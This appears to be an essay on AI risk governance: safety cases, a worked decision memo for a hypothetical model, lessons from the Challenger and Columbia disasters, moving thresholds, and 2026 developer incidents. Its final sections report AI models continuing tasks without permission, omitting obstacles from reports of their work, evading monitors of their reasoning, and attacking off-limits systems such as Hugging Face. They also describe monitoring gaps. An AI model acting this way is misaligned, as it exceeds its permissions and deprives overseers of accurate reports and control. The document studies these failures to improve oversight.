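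OpenAI's framework already contains much of the structure of a safety case. Each plausible route to severe harm needs at least one claim showing that the route is closed. For misuse, the claim can rest on refusals, monitoring or restricted access. The framework pairs each claim with possible tests. Tests of the monitoring claim, for example, measure how much misuse the monitors detect, how quickly staff fix a newly discovered weakness, and how many accounts a tester can create unnoticed.

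If a safety case needs only one of its claims to be true, adding a second claim makes it stronger. Larch's developer could argue both that Larch lacks the ability to help a gang and that the filter would stop the gang. The first claim has a 2.4% chance of being false. If the untested filter has a 50% chance of being useless, the chance that both claims are false is 1.2%, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because a criminal who found a better way to phrase requests might both get more skilled help from Larch and slip past the filter.

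When every premise of a case has to be true, each additional one makes the case weaker. A developer that is 95%, 90% and 60% sure of three independent premises can be only about 51% sure that all three are true. A memo that described them as "three lines of evidence" would make the case sound much stronger than it is.

The developer can find which assumption affects the risk estimate most by changing one at a time and recalculating. For Larch, the estimate of 2.4 in 10,000 depends on three main assumptions.

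| Assumption | Support | Plausible alternative | Risk with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of models like Larch are dangerous | Experience with a few similar models | 20% | 5.3 in 10,000 |
| The cyber test catches 80% of dangerous models | Results from the few models whose abilities are well known | 50% | 5.8 in 10,000 |
| A dangerous Larch has a 1% chance each year of causing a deadly attack | A guess by the developer's experts | 5% | 12 in 10,000 |

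The assumption in the last row has the weakest support and the largest effect, so it belongs in the memo next to the estimate. The other two can go in an appendix. A writer with room for one sentence could say, "The risk is about 2.4 in 10,000 if a dangerous Larch has a 1% chance each year of causing a deadly attack, but that 1% is a guess." An executive would then know what to ask about first.

A safety case also has a built-in bias, because its writers start from the claim that the system is safe and look for support. Larch's developer could ask another team to write the best case that Larch is dangerous. The memo's author would then have to address that team's strongest point instead of picking an objection that is easy to answer.

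### A memo for Larch

The memo below uses the figures assumed for Larch so far. The seven advisers and their votes are new inventions.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Whether to release Larch in five products next week. |
| Recommendation | Don't release it yet. Treat Larch as having reached the cyber capability threshold until security experts have attempted a realistic attack with its help. |
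| Result | Larch solved 30% of staged break-ins (95% interval 19.5–40.5%). The warning level is 35%. The estimated yearly risk of a deadly attack is 2.4 in 10,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. This assumes that a dangerous Larch has a 1% chance each year of causing such an attack, which is a guess. At 5%, the risk would be 12 in 10,000. |
| Not tested | The filter for attack code, two of the five products, the effects of training since the test six weeks ago, and whether Larch can help attackers avoid a security team. |
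| Strongest evidence against this recommendation | Larch scored below the warning level. On current estimates, it is about 40 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. |
| Dissent | Two of seven advisers would release Larch now in the three tested products, because it passed the test the company set in advance. |
| Conditions | For now, only staff in isolated environments may use Larch. Release the current version in the three tested products, with the filter on, if the experts fail and 300 independent attempts to get past the filter also fail. |
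| Expiry | 30 days from today, or earlier if anyone trains Larch further. The restrictions stay in place until the chief executive decides again. |

The request comes first in the memo because it determines which evidence matters. An executive asked to "note Larch's cyber results" would have nothing to approve or reject, and Larch might launch simply because nobody had objected. Stating the number of products also lets the executive approve some of them, such as by approving three and holding back two.

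The words "treat as" in the recommendation separate the action from the finding. The developer hasn't shown that Larch is dangerous, and it would be wrong to imply otherwise. OpenAI made the same distinction in August when, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that it hadn't classified Astra as Critical but couldn't rule it out. The company continued testing but paused the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access.

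The memo should report the result with its interval, because 30% alone looks like a pass. It should also give the executive the risk estimate and the limit, since the case for waiting depends more on them than on the score.

Readers tend to assume that a test covered everything in the request unless the memo lists what it left out. Meta commits to unusually detailed disclosures of this kind in the preparedness reports it publishes with its releases. These will cover the time and resources spent on evaluations, the access given to testers, and known problems that could keep test results from carrying over to real risks, such as changes in training that make a model's reasoning harder to interpret. An internal memo should disclose at least as much as a public report. In Larch's case, the most important gap to list is the untested filter, because the executive might count on it if the memo doesn't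 say it was untested.

This memo recommends waiting, so the strongest contrary evidence is the passing score. In a memo recommending release, it would be the top of the interval or the estimated risk. A writer who can't name any contrary evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. An executive can also check whether the recommendation holds despite this evidence. Here it does, because a 2.4% chance of danger is above the 1% at which restricting Larch becomes worthwhile.

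The dissenting advisers have a serious point. If the company can restrict a model that passed, employees may start to think the warning level is meaningless, and another team could later claim the same freedom to release a model that failed. The best answer is that the company also set its limit of 1 in 10,000 in advance, and Larch exceeds it. The executive might still side with the dissenters, but would know how many there were and why they disagreed. If the memo had reported only the majority's view, the executive might have first heard the objection from a product manager.

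The conditions establish how the next results will be interpreted before anyone has seen them. Even if the experts fail, the risk without restrictions could be as high as 1.4 in 10,000, so the memo also requires a working filter. If the filter removed two thirds of the risk, that figure would fall to about 0.5 in 10,000. If the experts succeed, the same filter would leave a risk of about 4 to 6 in 10,000. In that case, the developer couldn't release Larch without much stronger protection, however well the filter did in its test.

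One success in the 300 attempts would also block the release under the memo's wording. With one success, the developer couldn't claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. It could run more attempts after fixing the weakness, but it should start the count again.

The expiry keeps a temporary restriction from being forgotten and becoming permanent. The memo also needs to say what happens when it expires. Otherwise, a product team could argue after 30 days that the restrictions had lapsed with the memo. Keeping the restrictions in place by default gives the teams that want to launch a reason to get the experts' test done on time.

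The memo leaves out what a month's delay would mean for customers and sales, which Larch's executive would also want to know. The safety advisers are badly placed to estimate this, so the product team could supply it on a separate page. The executive should receive both pages together, because if a delay would do far more harm than the developer has assumed, the chance of danger would have to be higher to justify waiting.

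## How deadlines and incentives distort the evidence

The memo for Larch recommends waiting, but the product team has planned a launch for next week. Several people will shorten the evidence before the chief executive sees it, and their edits can reverse its meaning even if nobody lies.

| Writer | Text |
|---|---|
| Tester | Larch solved 30% of the break-ins (95% interval 19.5–40.5%). Nobody has tested the filter, and the test covers only three of the five products. |
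| Head of cyber testing | Larch solved 30%, below the 35% warning level, with some uncertainty. We have built a filter. |
| Product manager | Cyber: passed |

All three entries are accurate, but only the first gives the executive a reason to wait.

A deadline can also change what the safety team has to prove. By the developer's standards, Larch's 2.4% chance of being dangerous is too high to rule danger out and far too low to prove it. The developer would therefore delay Larch if the team had to prove it safe, but launch it on the same evidence if the team had to prove it dangerous. Once customers have a launch date, a company can easily slip from the first rule to the second without announcing the change.

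### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas leak through. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the launch didn't know the boosters' engineers had opposed it.

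Those engineers worked for a contractor, Morton Thiokol. On the afternoon before the launch, they learned the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of the O-rings on that flight. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joint too slowly. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

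Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, disputed the reasoning. One said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold didn't seem to explain the problem. When participants asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data.

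The argument about the 75°F flight was misleading because it considered only flights with damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appeared when the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

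If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This calculation would have been evidence against the claim that temperature didn't matter, though it couldn't have shown the engineers what would happen at 26°F, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. An AI developer can make the same mistake by studying only the runs in which a model misbehaved. If half of those runs involved long tasks, the developer can't tell whether misbehavior is more likely on long tasks without also counting the long tasks in which the model behaved well.

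Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol returned with a recommendation to launch. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that because every earlier shuttle had survived its O-ring damage.

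Some participants remembered the evening more favourably. Lund and the senior manager recalled an unemotional discussion of the facts, and a Marshall manager testified that anyone who wanted to speak could. They may be right, but people can discuss technical facts calmly and openly and still apply the wrong standard of proof. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

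The objection then dropped out of the summary. Marshall's shuttle manager chose not to report it to the next level of management, and Marshall's director heard the next morning that the two sides had settled the matter. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

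### The slide about Columbia's wing

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. The shuttle stayed in orbit for 16 days, so managers had time to assess the damage. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model and presented their results while the crew was still in space.

One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager would find this reassuring, because it meant the model had predicted more damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than the tests produced. In smaller type at the bottom, the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests. By these figures the foam was 640 times as large as the test pieces, so the title was a poor guide to Columbia's situation. The slide did describe the flight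 as "significantly" outside the test data, but it also used "significant" or "significantly" in several other lines, so the word no longer stood out.

The engineers wanted photographs of the wing taken from the ground or from military satellites, but managers didn't get them. The engineers again had to show that there was a danger, this time to get the pictures that might have revealed it. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

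The official inquiry devoted a page of its report to the slide. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, posted that page and commented that serious analysis requires serious tools. A written report would have had more room for an explanation but could have had the same misleading title. Putting the biggest gap between the test and the real situation first would probably help more.

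Suppose Larch's mock networks have 10 computers each and a typical hospital's has 5,000. The memo could begin its results with "We have not tested Larch on a network close to the size of a hospital's." An executive who read only that sentence would still know why the 30% figure might be a poor guide.

The slide also reached managers who already thought of foam as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's original design hadn't allowed for foam strikes. When shuttles returned safely after being hit, engineers counted those flights as evidence that the design could tolerate the damage. Later strikes became "in-family", NASA's term for problems within its past experience. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam came off on another flight, and managers gave the problem a lower classification than earlier cases. The board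 also criticised the lack of challenge through NASA's safety processes.

### Better numbers without a safer system

Before the Challenger launch, Marshall's engineering director wanted staff to close problems that had been open for a long time. Thiokol's Brian Russell asked to close the O-ring problem while he was still working on it. When the commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Although the O-rings had not changed, staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch, so it didn't come up as an open restriction in the final reviews. Two Marshall managers testified that the entry was an error and that they had rejected the request.

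An AI developer can improve its numbers in a similar way by repeating a test until a model passes. Suppose Larch's successor would solve 38% of break-ins like these on average. On one test of 40 tasks, it would have about a 30% chance of passing by scoring below 35%. If the team built five such tests with different tasks and reported only the lowest score, the chance of a pass would rise to about 83%. Reporting all five results together would give a much better estimate, around 38% with an interval of about 33–43%.

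A team might favor reassuring test results with good intentions. Testers who get a worrying score look for bugs in the test, and they often find some because most tests have bugs. They are more likely to stop checking after a reassuring score. To prevent this, the developer could log every run automatically, decide in advance which run counts, and list the others in the memo.

### Thresholds that move as models approach them

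NASA raised its limit for acceptable O-ring damage as flights showed more damage. The designers had expected no erosion. After some flights showed it, managers argued that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. The predicted worst case was 0.090 inches, which left a margin of about 5%. After later tests, NASA raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Then a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal, and only a second ring held the gas. Marshall's booster manager restricted further launches, but he waived the restriction six times in a row before Challenger.

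Test data supported some of these changes, and the later tests may have been better than the earlier ones, so a higher limit wasn't necessarily a worse one. But each change let the next flight go ahead, and more senior officials didn't know about the waivers.

The same thing can happen in AI safety policies. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's, and found that several commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

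| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Have outside experts test its safeguards | "May" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for automated AI research: substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
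| Google DeepMind | No allowance for competitors' risks | Can use risk relative to competitors to justify deployment |

These changes make it harder to tell whether either company became less careful. A company that says it "may" do something doesn't break its word by not doing it, and if AI doubled the pace of research, Google DeepMind could now argue about which historical rate to compare it with. The changes don't prove that either company became less careful, though, because a company may tighten its internal practice while loosening its public wording.

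Most of the twelve frameworks in the study also used wording that left pausing to the company's discretion. The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests firmer promises are possible.

Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its models had come close to some capability thresholds, but testing wasn't good enough to show whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness.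 Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, which calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the later requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It also publishes safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

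The obvious criticism is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as its models approached the thresholds, even though such a promise matters most when pausing is expensive. The announcement never mentions pausing, so a reader could miss the largest change. In Anthropic's favour, Stelling and colleagues note that it explained its reasoning publicly and at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind.

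### Correction or convenience?

Whether a change is a correction or merely convenient depends partly on what the developer has learned. If it learns that a test measures the wrong thing, it has a reason to change the threshold. If it learns that the safeguard costs more than expected, or that competitors won't adopt it, it has a reason to reconsider its promise, but the model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic's problem with biology tests is the first kind of reason, and its other two reasons are mostly the second kind. By this standard, the 2026 change was partly a correction and partly a decision to accept more risk. Anthropic's case for accepting more risk depends on whether a pause by one company would have done any good.

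A reviewer can also check whether the developer looked for errors that made the score too low as well as errors that made it too high. Suppose Larch's successor succeeds on 152 of 400 attempts, or 38%, which is above the 35% warning level. The team decides that four tasks, which the model solved all ten times, were unrealistically easy. Without them, the score is 112 of 360, or 31%, which is a pass. A reviewer then asks whether any tasks were unrealistically hard and finds four with broken software that the model never solved. With those removed too, the score is 112 of 320, which is exactly 35% and therefore reaches the warning level. The team may have been right about the easy tasks, but it got a pass by looking only for errors that made the score too high.

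A developer can apply a few other checks before it accepts a new threshold:

- It can ask whether the change would have seemed sensible before anyone saw the score. A written proposal from before the test is good evidence that it would.
- It can report the result under both the old rule and the new one, as JPMorgan might have done when it changed its risk model.
- It can name a result that would still block a release. If nobody can think of one, the threshold no longer has a purpose.
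- It can have the change approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the launch.

None of these is conclusive. A team that can guess the score could propose a convenient change well before a test, and somebody may find a genuine error only because they checked after a surprising result.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Someone also has to be responsible for noticing when a threshold moves. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added a response from an OpenAI spokesperson, who denied that the company had disbanded the team. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting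 to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report, and TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts disagree about whether the team still exists, but agree that senior staff in different areas are responsible for different risks. TNW gives arguments for and against that arrangement. People who work closely with the engineers may spot problems sooner and get them fixed more easily, whereas a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten. But there may be no team that sees all the risks, and an expert on a product team may find it harder to object to a launch.

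The Columbia board found a similar gap at NASA, which kept risk data in several databases and had no adequate way to combine them. At OpenAI, the head of safety or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the data, and how well they do it matters more than the team's name. TNW also points out that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, so the change hadn't removed the company's ability to stop.

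### What METR found in Anthropic's report

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its rating.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions' wording could have affected the answers. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". More broadly, METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all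 of it.

The missing answer is the clearest mistake, but the small sample probably causes far more uncertainty, unless the person who didn't answer had a special reason to say yes. Suppose a developer asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace them, and all 20 say no. The true share who would say yes could still be as high as 14%. If one of the 20 never answered, that limit rises only to about 15%.

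METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it had since tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR's tests are good additional evidence. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, because a company that automated its research might not disclose it.

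METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make. These changes are the closest thing to a reply that METR describes, and they suggest that the review improved the published argument. But the review came about three months after the report, so it could more easily correct the record than influence the original decision to release the model.

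### What dissenters, evaluators and auditors can catch

The checks on a developer fail in different ways, so one can sometimes catch what another misses.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | An objection that somebody left out of the summary | A danger that everyone has come to accept | Anthropic's board receives internal comments; OpenAI's published rules don't guarantee this |
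| Staff reporting channels | A breach of the company's rules | A misleading result that breaks no rule | Four of twelve developers had strong public commitments in 2025 |
| Embedded evaluators | Omitted runs, broken tools, and logs that contradict the memo | Anything outside their access or after they leave | OpenAI has named four organisations |
| Outside auditors | Failure to follow a published framework | A framework that is too weak or vague | Start of audits unconfirmed |

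Recorded dissent might have stopped Challenger's launch. After Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody answered. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly still disagreed, but he thought the managers had already decided and he had done all he could. An AI developer would learn more by asking each adviser separately, in writing, before the discussion ends.

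The answer also has to be clear. On the morning of the launch, the shuttle's builder, Rockwell, worried that ice on the launch pad could damage the heat-resistant tiles, and its representative told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that the shuttle was safe to fly. Rockwell meant to oppose the launch, but NASA's managers thought it was only expressing a reservation. The commission found the recommendation ambiguous and also criticised NASA's response to it. An adviser who writes "we cannot rule out danger" about Larch could cause the same confusion, so the form should require advisers to choose "release" or "don't release" and give their reasons underneath.

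But recorded dissent would have helped much less with the foam problem before Columbia's last flight. The Columbia board found no series of memos expressing growing concern, like those booster engineers wrote before the Challenger accident. If a whole team has got used to a problem, nobody dissents, and an outsider may have to ask why the team accepts it.

Staff who see managers hiding something need a way to report it without going through those managers. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously, promised protection from retaliation, and let reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the board. G42, Microsoft and xAI also scored well. OpenAI scored lower because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but didn't promise protection from retaliation. A channel for reporting breaches may not help when someone cuts a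 tester's caveats, because that may not break any rules, and the channel may also be too slow if the launch is the next day.

Embedded evaluators can compare a memo with the original logs, so they are the best placed to notice when a team ran five tests and reported one. In 2025, none of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo goes further, because it bars OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo's people are at OpenAI for only four months.

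Auditors can take a longer view, but they need a definite rule to check. State laws and the White House accord of September 2026 provide for outside auditors, though the accord is voluntary. California can already fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a developer a reason to write "may" instead of "will", because a vaguer framework is harder to violate. An audit that checks only compliance would also reward vaguer wording, so auditors should also judge whether the commitments are adequate.

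The Columbia board recommended a more powerful authority than any of these, an independent group of engineers with sole power to waive technical standards and decide what counted as an anomaly. The group would also check that each shuttle was ready to launch, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. For Larch, such a group would have to approve any change to the 40 tasks or the 35% warning level. Its independence would depend on who funded it. NASA had strengthened its safety organisation after Challenger, but by 2003 the safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, and the board found that this limited their ability to oversee the programme.

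## When new evidence should reopen a decision

Suppose the security experts can't carry out a realistic attack with Larch's help, all 300 attempts to get past the filter fail, and the chief executive approves Larch for the three tested products. The approval is based on what testers could get Larch to do that month with the tools they had. A year later, criminals will have better tools, and Larch may still be on sale.

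### Why an approval needs an expiry date and triggers

A trigger is an event that requires the developer to review a decision. It can prompt a review quickly, but only if somebody notices it. An expiry date also covers changes that nobody noticed, such as a slow improvement in the software criminals use, because staff have to repeat the tests even if they think nothing has changed.

The developer can use the rate at which scores rise to estimate how long an approval should last. Suppose better tools and instructions added about one point a month to the scores of its earlier models. Larch is five points below the warning level, so at that rate it would reach the level in about five months, and a three-month approval would leave some room for error.

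Larch shouldn't shut down overnight when its approval expires, since a hospital may depend on it. The developer could stop adding customers and features on the expiry date, then withdraw Larch two weeks later if nobody has renewed the approval. The triggers also need default actions in case nobody responds to them.

| Change | Trigger for Larch | Default until a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Any team scores 35% or more on the staged break-ins | No new products and no new tool connections |
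| New tools | Somebody publishes software that helps models attack networks | Testers rerun the break-ins with it within two weeks |
| Wider access | A team wants to add a product, a permission or a larger group of users | The old terms stay in force |
| Failed safeguard | Testers confirm one way past the filter, or find traffic that doesn't go through it | Engineers fix it within a day or turn off Larch's coding tools |
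| Incident | Larch acts outside its permissions, or investigators link it to an attack | Staff suspend the affected product |

OpenAI has proposed that all AI developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, the Greek site InfoCom reported in December 2026. The main test would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity can't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer that relied on perplexity alone would therefore miss much of the danger from better elicitation and new tools, which can make a model more useful to a criminal without changing how well it predicts text.

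### How often Anthropic and OpenAI look again

Anthropic publishes its schedule in its scaling policy. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitments under EU rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular update | A Risk Report every three to six months | A review at least every six months of whether to update the reports on its most capable models |
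| Early update for released models | When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed | When further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk |
| Early update for internal models | Within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research | Not part of the commitments Blockport describes |

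Anthropic's 30 days start when it makes the determination, which may be long after employees start using the model. If a developer with this rule began using a model on 1 March and concluded on 1 May that it was much riskier than its predecessors, it could wait until 31 May to publish the analysis, after three months of use. A jump in cyber ability alone wouldn't start the 30 days, because the rule covers only misalignment and automated research. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's core threat models leave out cyber risks.

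A regular report can also be fairly old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic's August report described the situation on 15 July. If the next report came six months after publication, readers would by then be relying on evidence about seven months old.

OpenAI's six-month review can end without a new report. It also covers only the company's most capable models, so an older model could drop out of the review while many people still use it.

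Both schedules set deadlines for documents, but neither company commits in these rules to withdraw a model if a document is late. An executive who wants an approval to lapse therefore has to write that into the approval.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

In under four weeks, OpenAI changed its position several times on whether the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of the following table comes from the company's own posts.

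| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Critical threshold | Action | Unpublished at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | A few days of internal tests, plus expert assessments | Not ruled out | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Test scores and the probability that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | The same preliminary evidence and the Hugging Face incident | Not ruled out | Widened monitoring and kept its largest planned training run on hold | Technical report on the incident and exact conditions for starting the run |
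| 1 September | New cyber tests and expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Reached | Limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers | Testers' names and how often misuse gets past all the safeguards together |
| 3 September | The test results in the system card | Reached, with safeguards OpenAI judged sufficient | Began the restricted rollout | Records of the internal discussion |

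OpenAI reached its August conclusion one evening and announced it the next day. It could act quickly because a serious doubt was enough, and its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also told the White House about the delay. But OpenAI gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Astra was close to the threshold or far beyond it.

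Evidence that a safeguard failed on one model can reopen decisions about every model that depends on that safeguard. The changes on 18 August came partly from another model's failure, since Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

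By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence about Astra's capability. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI wrote another test using 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it found more unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

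This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the first route to the Critical threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and the post describes only a few. OpenAI had to judge that Astra would do as well against others, which seems reasonable for a precaution.

The evidence on misuse was less complete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and other monitoring to catch attempts that get past the refusals. An executive deciding on release would need to know how often an attempt gets past all of these safeguards, because the risk from the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse depends on how many the others catch.

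OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later. It had earlier said in general terms that it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, so outsiders couldn't check whether the run had met a fixed standard. It published the detailed results in the system card on the day the rollout began, also too late for outside critics to influence the launch.

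The condition for widening access was vague too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would give more defenders access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". A clearer condition might be that the safeguards block fewer than 5% of legitimate defensive requests and that staff find no serious misuse for 30 days. Waiting has a downside, because the restrictions also prevent some legitimate work to find and fix flaws before criminals use them.

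### GPT-6.1 Astra and the version that replaced it

Approving one version of a model doesn't settle whether to release the next. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later that month, it held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, which continued tasks without permission and was less honest about its actions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a change log that makes later corrections easier to trace. thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better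 at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Its resistance to jailbreaks also got worse at first, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

Leaving out obstacles is closely related to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. A reader would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to judge how much OpenAI had fixed before releasing GPT-6.2. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores are a bad sign because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve.

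GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to customers at its High level for AI self-improvement. A company already using GPT-6 Astra would have good reason to repeat its own tests before switching, particularly if its staff rely on the model's reports of its own actions.

### Two controls that weren't running

Triggers for failed safeguards work only if somebody notices the failure. In two cases that became public in 2026, the developer believed a control was protecting it when the control wasn't running.

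| | Anthropic's contractor traffic | OpenAI's cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| What decision-makers believed | Filters against help with biological weapons covered the important routes to the models | Monitoring covered the riskiest work |
| What was true | The filters didn't run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms for eleven months | The model that broke into Hugging Face ran without monitoring |
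| Indicator that would have shown the difference | Share of exchanges that go through the filters, for each platform | Share of tool-using runs with monitoring, plus a list of the exceptions |

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic didn't log this traffic for review, so a dashboard that counted alarms would have shown none from it.

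Tracking filter coverage would have exposed the gap almost immediately. The 133 million exchanges average roughly 400,000 a day, and the number of exchanges Anthropic's models answered would have exceeded the number the filters checked by at least that many. Staff could also have sent a harmless test request through each platform every day and confirmed that the filter blocked it.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the traffic, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because they read only 30 of the 378, as many as 35 or so of those could still have been misuse, by the same 95% standard as for clean test runs.

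The larger uncertainty is how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which Anthropic could estimate by hiding known examples in the traffic. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks other gaps like it are more likely than it had believed. It has changed its assessment of February's risk from "very low" to "low". The February report hadn't counted the human-feedback platforms as places where misuse could happen, so its readers had no reason to ask whether the filters covered them.

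OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs. Constantin reports that, according to Pachocki, the model in the Hugging Face incident went unmonitored because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that monitors only the models it thinks are dangerous will tend to miss the ones it has misjudged. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, which avoids this problem for those deployments.

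Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the safeguards were probably good enough, and the problem was where the company had switched them on. A dashboard row reporting a monitor's test results wouldn't have revealed that problem.

OpenAI also built a new test from the incident to check whether a model goes after off-limits systems instead of doing its assigned task. In tests simulating the original evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to do this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a useful improvement, but thezvi describes Astra as highly aware of being evaluated, which weakens the evidence.

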